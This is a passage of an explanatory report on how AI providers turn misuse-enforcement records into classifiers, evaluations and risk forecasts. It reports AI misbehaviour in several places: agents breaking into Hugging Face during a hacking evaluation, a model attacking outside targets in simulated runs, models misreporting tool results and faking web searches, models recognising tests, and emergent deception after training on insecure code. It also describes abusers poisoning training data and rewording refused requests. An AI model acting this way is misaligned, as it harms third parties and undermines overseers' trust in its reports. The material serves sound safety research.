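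Auditing a random sample of labels doesn't help much either when violations are rare. If 0.04% of texts involve self-harm, a labeller who marks everything as harmless is right 99.96% of the time. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier scored as likely violations.

### Easy catches

Even perfect labels can't correct for abusers who never enter the records. In the earlier example, a provider caught 450 of 900 unskilled abusers but only 5 of 100 skilled ones. Suppose it trains a new classifier on those cases and then catches 80% of the unskilled abusers but still only 5% of the skilled ones. Its total rises from 455 to 725, which looks like a success. But skilled abusers fall from 1.1% to 0.7% of its cases, so the next training set will be even more one-sided.

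Giving the five skilled cases more weight helps only a little, because the classifier may learn details peculiar to those five people. Adding variants of the cases can help it generalize to other topics and wordings, as it did for Peng and colleagues, but the variants are still based on methods that somebody noticed. A provider also needs examples from other sources, such as random samples of traffic and attacks by testers who try to stay hidden.

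### Abusers who respond

Abusers can see some of the results of training. When a model refuses a request, they know at once and can reword it or try another company's model, as the covert platform for life scientists did. An account score reveals less because the user doesn't see it until the provider acts. But if the provider delays action to keep its methods secret, the misuse continues.

Attackers might also plant misleading data. A group with thousands of accounts could fill the records with examples that make its own activity look normal, or file false reports so that a classifier treats a rival's language as abusive. Email spammers have tried something similar by marking their own messages as legitimate. Active learning could make the problem worse, because it sends labellers the texts the classifier is least certain about, and an attacker may be able to produce many of those.

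A provider can limit the damage that a group of linked accounts does to a classifier by capping the number of training examples taken from the group. With a cap of 20, a reseller's pool of 5,000 accounts would have no more influence than a single busy customer. This works only if the provider has recognised that the accounts are linked. The provider should also keep a fixed set of carefully checked examples and reject any new classifier that suddenly does worse on them.

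### Harmful text as training material

Classifiers produce scores, so training one on scam scripts carries little risk that it will write scams. But a language model learns to produce the kind of text it trains on. During safety training, a provider can include the harmful request in the model's input but train it to produce only the desired response. The old harmful answer can show reviewers what went wrong, but the provider shouldn't train the model to imitate it.

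Training on bad examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared. A provider that accidentally trained on conversations in which its model had helped a hacker could therefore make the model hostile or deceptive in other conversations, as well as more willing to help hackers.

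### When a request has no correct label

Even a perfect reviewer can't label a dual-use request from its text alone. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about such a component could come from a drug developer or a poisoner. If one in 50,000 people who ask it wants a poison, the provider can use more data to estimate that proportion better, but not to identify which person is asking.

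The provider then has to decide which users to restrict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. The less capable Opus 5 answered the flagged questions instead. This affected professional researchers as well as people who wanted to understand a lab result. Anthropic accepted this because it judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

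In August 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's tests, switches to the weaker model for biology questions fell by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't give a comparable figure for what it misses. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for professional research or drug development.

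The five biology cases led Anthropic to conclude that classifiers aren't enough on their own. It argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through *trusted access*, in which a provider checks who users are and what they intend to do before relaxing safeguards. Classifiers would still block the most dangerous content. Anthropic also wants to retain some data so it can notice if an approved user starts doing something else.

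Anthropic and OpenAI now both give vetted users access that others don't have. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive safeguards for biology, and its *Cyber Verification Program* has offered security professionals three levels of access since October 2026. Its most capable model for both fields, Claude Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that eligible organisations around the world have been able to use since September.

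OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers. The program is open to select institutions and considers their biosafety and security controls. Applicants for OpenAI's general models must also describe their organisation and planned uses, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A large university can probably supply this information easily, but an independent scientist or a small laboratory may find it much harder, and a scientist in a country the provider doesn't serve may have no way to qualify.

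Vetting also establishes who someone is more reliably than how their work will be used. At least one of the researchers in Anthropic's biology cases had credible institutional backing. A scientist who sincerely believes a weapons programme is defensive could pass vetting without lying. Approved accounts would also be valuable to thieves and resellers, so the provider would still need to watch for changes in how people use them.

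Trusted access could also improve the training data. With permission, a provider could use conversations from verified researchers as examples of harmless near-misses, and it could be much more confident that these were harmless than it could be with dismissed flags. It would have to be careful about whose work the conversations represent, because a classifier trained mainly on legitimate biology from large, well-funded institutions might refuse everyone else more often.

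## How can enforcement records be turned into evaluations?

Once a provider has retrained its model on the imaginary investment scam, it will want to test whether the model still helps with that scam. It needs a separate test to measure how often the model helps with fraud of any kind in ordinary use.

To check whether the new model would help with the scam, staff can give it conversations in which the old model helped the scammers. This is a *hard-case test*, and enforcement records are a natural source of such cases. To measure how often failures happen, staff have to run the model on *representative traffic*, a random sample of real conversations, most of which have nothing to do with fraud. A model that fails 20 of 200 hard cases, or 10%, might fail in only one in 10,000 real conversations, because few users ask for anything like the hard cases.

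### From a case file to a test item

Suppose the case file includes a conversation in which a scammer asked the old model for several friendly messages, then for one pressing a pensioner to send more money, and the model wrote it. Staff cut the conversation just before that last reply, so the new model must write its own. They replace the victim's details and write a grading rule. For example, the model fails if it writes the pressure message, and passes if it declines or warns that the exchange looks like fraud. They also add a similar but harmless request, such as one for a real bank's letter about a late payment, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

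A model's answers vary between runs, so staff should run the old model on the test as well as the new one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 borderline conversations, and the provider builds its test from the 100 that happened to go wrong. On a second run, the same model would fail only about 10 of those 100. Compared with the original 100 failures, this would look like a 90% improvement, although the model hadn't changed.

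The grading rule also determines what a pass means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test built from conversations that users had reported for factual errors. Users report these errors in a similar way to abuse, though the errors aren't misuse. OpenAI measures whether the new model repeats the reported error, and separately whether it makes any error at all. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. A provider could grade the scam case the same way, since a model might refuse to write the pressure message but still help the scammer choose the next victim.

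### Keeping test cases out of training

As with classifiers, all records from a scam network must go in either the training set or the test set, or the model can pass by remembering the answer. Every variant that a language model writes from a case must go in the same set as the case, so staff should assign the case to a set when investigators close it, before anyone makes variants.

Reserving cases for testing is difficult when there are few of them. If a provider has 40 cases of a rare kind of misuse and reserves 10 for testing, it loses a quarter of its training material. Even if the model passes all 10, it could still fail about a quarter of similar cases, because 10 successes are weak evidence. The provider could instead train on all 40 and test on cases that investigators close after training ends.

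OpenAI used versions of both approaches for Astra. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. OpenAI also finished training Astra before it wrote some of the tests of whether the model respects restrictions.

Known attacks are still useful for checking that old problems haven't returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this kind of *regression testing*, in which the company tries jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model. But the results tend to overstate how much the new model has improved. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score worse. A new model that was just as easy to jailbreak overall might still score better, because it could have different weaknesses.

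A perfect score on a test for a known failure can establish very little, as a recent example shows. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test from the incident by taking the hardest exercises from the same evaluation and placing a tempting target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it created no training exercises aimed at this test, although it penalises cheating in training generally.

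The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in a related situation, a simulated hacking exercise that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so these numbers may overstate what it would do to real systems. Even so, a perfect score on the test built from the Hugging Face incident did not mean that Astra would behave well in a similar situation.

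### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's main hard-case test of harmful content is a set of conversations called *Production Benchmarks*. OpenAI introduced it because its earlier tests had become relatively *saturated*, meaning that models scored so close to 100% that their results hardly differed. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the conversations represent challenging examples from production data, and OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

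OpenAI runs the benchmarks without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The scores below, from May 2026, are the percentage of responses that didn't break OpenAI's content rules.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 92.5 | 93.4 | No |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 92.7 | 95.7 | No |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 94.3 | No |
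| Hate | 90.4 | 82.7 | No |
| Self-harm | 88.4 | 87.8 | No |
| Gore | 86.7 | 70.3 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 85.7 | 80.6 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5 | 81.0 | No |

OpenAI tested significance by comparing the number of conversations that only the new model failed with the number that only the old model failed. Counts of 20 and 5, for example, would be unlikely to arise by chance. The score for hate fell further than the score for sexual content, but only the fall in sexual content was significant, perhaps because there were fewer hate conversations. OpenAI describes the models as comparable wherever the difference wasn't significant. For hate, it would be more accurate to say the test was too imprecise to show whether the new model was worse.

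Results on hard cases can also differ from results in real use. In a separate test with simulated users who tried to provoke bad responses, GPT-5.5 Instant's score for not encouraging emotional dependence fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. The fall wasn't significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in responses that encouraged dependence when it tried the model with real users. It said it would investigate the disparity.

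GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's safety evaluations, including the Production Benmarks. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, so it didn't get its scores simply by refusing more. The measure now covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, still reports results on challenging prompts. OpenAI changes its rules, graders and conversations over time, and cautions that readers generally shouldn't compare the latest scores directly with those in older reports.

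### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI published a different kind of evaluation in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave before anyone used it. Their method works in five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep everything up to each message, and delete what followed.
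2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another model grade each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software removed identifying details from the conversations before the researchers used them. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex.

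Researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the reasoning versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine included deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

In their best-known result, replay correctly predicted whether the rate of harmful content would rise or fall from one model to the next in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's published scores on *Challenging Prompts*, real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13 (54%).

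Replay predicted changes better than the Challenging Prompts did, but the gap rests on few cases. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses came from extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, each got 7 of 9 right.

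Replay can also estimate how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

### Did replay beat a simple guess?

Williams and colleagues registered in advance a test of replay on GPT-5.4 against the hardest baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was slightly worse on average, so the study found no overall gain.

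Part of the reason is that many of the rates barely moved. Replay came closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But OpenAI can't know which rates will change until after the release, so it has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large increase.

Two of the forecasts show what is at stake in that decision (rates per 100,000 replies):

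| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its tools' results more often. A forecast based on the previous model's rate could not have predicted this increase. But replay was wrong about *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

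Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect copy of the product should have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates often differed. They estimate that with a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main fault, but only forecasts for later models can confirm how much that helped.

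The researchers also disclosed changes to the test. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the system and replaced the forecasts six weeks later, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made replay look worse. Replay still gave better rate estimates than the Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content, down from 8. The researchers don't treat this finding as confirmed because it depends on a correction they made after seeing the results.

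### What the hard cases could and couldn't predict

The study is unusually good evidence about selected records, because it has scores on hard cases and rates in real use for the same models. These are some of the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Category | Hard cases failed | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
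| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |

GPT-5.4 passed every hard case on non-violent wrongdoing, which includes help with fraud and other crimes, but its failure rate in real use fell by only about a seventh. The model evidently still failed in ways the test didn't cover, and a provider that looked only at the hard cases would have missed those failures.

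The hard cases also misrepresent which problems are most common. GPT-5.4 failed the cases on graphic violence more than twice as often as those on sexual content, but in real use, failures on sexual content were eight times as common as failures on graphic violence. Hard cases are still useful because they correctly showed that hate was getting worse, and they let a provider study failures that are too rare or too serious to wait for in a random sample. But a provider shouldn't use them to estimate how often failures happen.

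### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of those from traditional evaluations. Most of the traditional evaluations were artificial, however. OpenAI notes that tests drawn from real traffic largely avoid being recognised, so replay has less of an advantage over tests built from enforcement records.

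Evaluation awareness may be returning as a problem as models improve and do more complicated work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another model imitating the tools so that Astra couldn't damage real systems. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

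Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The difference was about as large after OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is some evidence that Astra really behaved better, but signs of a test can affect a model's behaviour even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test.

### What replay misses about misuse

Replay measures the model's behaviour without showing the user's intent. A grader would pass Claude's help with the Moscow buyer's routine requests to suppliers, so replay can't show how many users are evading trade controls. It also forecasts only the model's behaviour, not what abusers will try next.

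It also tests one reply at a time, although harm can build up over a long conversation or come from how people use the output. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed children. They linked the harm more often to misuse, weak governance or how the system was deployed than to defects in the model itself. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They point out that such a conversation can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. Two coders agreed only moderately on the causes, and news coverage affects which incidents become public, so the exact ranking of causes is uncertain.

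The study of ChatGPT didn't cover coding agents or API traffic, and it left out any abusers who had opted out of training. These exclusions matter more for studying misuse than for most other purposes, because many of the most serious hacking cases involved coding agents and resellers depend on API access.

A new model can attract different users. If it is much better at finding software flaws, hackers will bring it requests they never made to the old one, and replays of old conversations won't include those requests. The replayed conversations also contain the old model's replies. If the old model refused a scammer who then gave up, researchers can't see what the scammer would have asked after getting help.

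OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Random audits have a similar limit. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling could help, but OpenAI still considers hard-case tests and red-teaming necessary for such rare risks.

Finally, the same model graded the replies before and after release, so a consistent grading error would affect both rates and the forecast could still look accurate. The study therefore shows that OpenAI can often predict the rates its grader will produce, but not that those rates are correct.

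### A test that outsiders can run

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, which contains about a million public chats from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to let their chats be published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of three newer models. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison, but not for ranking models that misbehave at similar rates.

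*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real-world rate, although people wrote those chats before the behaviour existed. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on deceptive behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. However, the errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

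Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both comparisons, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. They aren't sure why. WildChat might reveal signs of serious problems, or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model did the grading and may have favoured OpenAI's models.

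WildChat is also limited for studying misuse because it probably includes few professional criminals, who had little reason to use a chatbot that would publish their conversations. Outsiders can still use it to estimate how a model treats ordinary users. About two-thirds of the sampled chats contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies help build newer public collections, with users' consent, and check them against private data. These collections would need to include long tasks with tools, because WildChat is weakest there and many of the most serious hacking cases have involved such tasks.

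## What can the records say about future risk?

OpenAI's replay study predicted how often a new model would misbehave, but a provider also wants to know what abusers will do next. Enforcement records help a great deal in predicting how often a known kind of misuse will recur, somewhat in predicting which actors will adopt a method that others already use, and very little in predicting whether someone will use AI to cause a severe harm that nobody has caused with it before.

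A provider that shuts down 100, 110 and 120 investment-scam networks in three successive quarters can reasonably expect to shut down about 130 in the next. This forecast can work even if the provider doesn't know how many networks it misses, as long as it keeps missing the same share. A new classifier would make the forecast less reliable, but the provider knows when it changed the classifier and can run the old one alongside it for a while to compare their counts. It also learns within three months whether each forecast was right, so it has many chances to improve its forecasting.

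Forecasts of adoption have fewer precedents. Anthropic detected GTG-1002's largely automated espionage in September 2025, and a year later it reported finding the same method in every class of hacker it had investigated. Klein had said the hardest part of the original campaign was building the software that coordinated the copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, anyone can now download attack software that does much of the same job. An analyst who knew what was holding other groups back could have predicted that the method would spread once such software was available. But one example isn't enough to estimate how fast the next method will spread. Better detection may also explain part of the rise in higher-risk accounts from 33% to 56%.

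Some methods may spread where no provider can see them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that scientists broadly expect hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model to spread within months, partly through open models with ineffective safeguards. Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Mythos itself when it published its September report, so the forecast relies on what such models can do in tests. If it comes true through open models, much of the evidence will come from victims.

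There are no recorded cases to count for the third forecast. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing the most dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. None of the published misuse cases described so far comes close to either threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports many incidents and rapid growth in misuse and crime, but its evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments.

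### How much does it mean to find nothing?

The $3/n$ limit for random audits applies to any set of $n$ independent trials. If each trial has a probability $p$ of producing a case, the chance of seeing no cases is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the provider detects each case only with probability $d$, the bound rises to

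$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

A provider with 100 million accounts, each belonging to a different person, might find nobody seriously seeking help with a biological weapon in a year. With perfect detection, it could conclude that the true rate is probably no higher than three such people a year. If it detects 30% of them, the bound is ten. These numbers would be the same for a service of any size, because a larger service has a lower bound on the rate per person but more people.

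A provider may also want to know about one particular actor. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a certain group is attempting something, and that they would catch it 30% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.70}{0.20 \times 0.70 + 0.80} \approx 15\%$$

The search has barely changed the estimate. Much better detection would have changed it a lot:

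| Chance of detecting an attempt | Upper bound on attempts a year, if none found | Probability that the suspected group is trying, if nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 3 | 1% |
| 30% | 10 | 15% |
| 5% | 60 | 19% |

Searching again may not lower the estimate. If three searches each have an independent 30% chance of finding the group and all fail, the estimate falls to about 8%. But if investigators miss the group because it runs an open-weight model privately, they will miss it every time, and the estimate should stay near 15%.

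The result also depends on what counts as a trial. For the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack, each year is one trial, so four years without an attack are compatible, at the same 95% level, with a risk of up to 53% a year. Most people would estimate a lower risk, but for reasons other than those four years. The years also aren't equivalent trials, because the lack of attacks with the models of 2023 is weak evidence about what people will do with much better ones.

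The same reasoning applies to the contractors whose chats Anthropic failed to filter. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. If one person in 100,000 would seriously try to get help with a weapon, there is a 61% chance that a group of 50,000 includes no one who would. Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but at that rate this was the most likely result even if the general public badly needs the filters.

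### What OpenAI expected and what it found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) offers a rare comparison between an early forecast and real cases. OpenAI had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, particularly influence campaigns, and began giving developers access to its models in June 2020. At first it designed its rules and detection for the risks it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model.

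By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes. Some promoted dubious medical products through spam, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some of this misuse and had expected other kinds to be less common.

Selection bias usually leads enforcement teams to find the misuse they are looking for. OpenAI also found a lot of misuse it wasn't looking for, which suggests that its expectations were inaccurate. However, it gave no counts for each type of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how inaccurate they were.

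OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

Later cases partly support this revised view. The operators who promoted the International Burke Institute used ChatGPT mainly for short posts and replies, while the institute copied most of its articles from elsewhere. But misuse for long texts also continued. The fake news network that Anthropic found published thousands of articles, although they attracted few readers.

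The concern about malware looks more justified now than it did in 2022. Two-thirds of the 832 hacking accounts in Guru and colleagues' study had used Claude to develop malware. Because Anthropic selected these accounts for hacking, they can't show whether malware is more common than spam. But they show that OpenAI would have been wrong to stop preparing for malware just because other misuse was more prominent at first. The early cases were a good guide to what people wanted from GPT-3, but not to what they would do with much more capable models.

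### An incident index built partly from bans

Insurers usually forecast losses from past claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this will work poorly for AI agents. The length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a forecast fitted to old losses is soon outdated. They still tried to use public data to build a rough equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

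Their incident index averages four series, each measured relative to its starting level:

- public reports in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI
- OpenAI's content moderation figures and child-safety reports
- Anthropic's banned accounts and child-safety reports
- lawsuits involving generative AI, mostly in the US

They compare this with an index of AI use, which combines the number of users, daily messages, text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to about 3.8 times its original level and the usage index to about 19 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

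Trout and colleagues tested this result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out the incident database and the lawsuits, so it measured incidents using only the two companies' own figures, and its incident index rose to almost 146 times its starting level. They attribute this to gaps in the data for 2023, when Anthropic published no ban figures and OpenAI's figures were incomplete. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the enforcement figures alone can't support the finding that AI is becoming safer per unit of use.

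In one comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge biases in their data. A company that spends more on detection finds more violations, and its criteria can change over time. The figures combine harm that happened with harm that the company prevented, and some of OpenAI's notices may be duplicates. The researchers had to estimate Anthropic's bans for part of 2024, and they left out a bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links that would have made up more than 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative actions that year. Publicity can lead people to report more incidents, although the researchers suspect that growing underreporting has a larger effect.

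They argue that counting prevented harms makes their conclusion more cautious because it inflates the incident index. The index measures growth from a starting level, so counting prevented harms inflates it only if they grew faster than actual harms. That may well have happened as companies improved their detection, but the data can't confirm it.

Adding 2026 would make the problem with bans much worse. Anthropic banned more than five times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, and some of the increase probably came from action against resellers. The index could jump even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

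The ratio of incidents to use can fall even while incidents increase. On this index, incidents nearly quadrupled, and the ratio fell only because use grew faster. The index counts a rude message and a wrongful death equally if each leads to one report, so it can't show whether the worst losses are getting worse. For pricing insurance, Trout and colleagues favour realistic tests of each AI system, which can account for abilities that haven't yet caused a loss.

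### Models that estimate harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine past cases with such tests. Their project, led by the research group SaferAI, covers nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each type they multiply four factors:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

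For example, if 100 criminal groups each made 10 attempts a year, succeeded 5% of the time and caused $200,000 of damage per success, the total would be $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only 20%, the total would roughly double, to about $20.7 million. Errors also multiply, so if all four estimates were twice the true values, the result would be 16 times too high.

Murray and colleagues use real cases mainly to choose the attacks and estimate how much harm they would cause without AI. They favour attacks that have been common, and they started their list from the attack types in Rodriguez and colleagues' study, which drew on Google's records. They base their estimates of harm without AI on threat intelligence, police and government data, security companies' figures and case studies. Most of these data predate attackers' widespread use of AI, which makes them useful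 for this purpose but leaves the estimates somewhat out of date.

The estimates of AI's effect come from a different source. Experts look at the hardest task an AI system can solve on a hacking benchmark and estimate how a system with that ability would change each factor. Nine human experts did this for one type of attack, ransomware against small companies, and language models playing the part of experts did it for all nine types.

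With the best AI available at the time, estimated harm rose for seven of the nine attack types, most of all for amateur phishing, and fell for state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates, which artificially lowered the averages.

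Cases can help check such a result. GTG-1002 lost time to Claude's false claims about stolen passwords, but Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. The Russian group GTG-20006 later used AI at every stage. These cases make it hard to believe that AI generally reduces the harm from state espionage, but they don't refute the estimate, because the two groups may not belong to the study's highest tier of state operations.

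Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. Attackers say little about their operations and mostly reveal successes, while victims may keep attacks secret. Data on how often each step of an attack succeeds are especially rare. A provider's records could improve estimates of the number of actors and attempts, if the provider also estimated how many it misses. The records would be less useful for estimating success and damage, which usually occur where the provider can't see them.

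Recorded losses can be far below actual ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Underreporting explains only part of the gap, because the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. A company that set its safeguards by reported losses alone would still probably underestimate the harm substantially.

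Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to compare companies' safety rules, and add a factor for how the company releases the model. For example, releasing a model's weights openly can increase the expected harm because users can remove the safeguards. They chose many of the values themselves to illustrate the method, so their results for hacking are also provisional. They found too little evidence to justify any number for biological weapons.

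Researchers can ask experts when there are no cases to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from around the world. One of the risks in the survey was that AI would develop dangerous capabilities, which could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or accidents. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from this risk between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continued. The 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not about the true probability. Unlike a forecast of next quarter's scams, the estimate can't be tested against a series of past results.

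### How companies use cases to set safeguards

Companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on what a model can do, not on how people have already misused it. A model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards even if no one has misused it. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the dangerous capabilities the framework describes.

Past cases can influence which capabilities a company tracks. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, OpenAI requires the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A recorded case is good evidence that a harm is plausible, but a company that required one would overlook many new harms. Misuse can also reveal an ability that testers missed. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's statement that a one-time test gives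 "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use and misuse.

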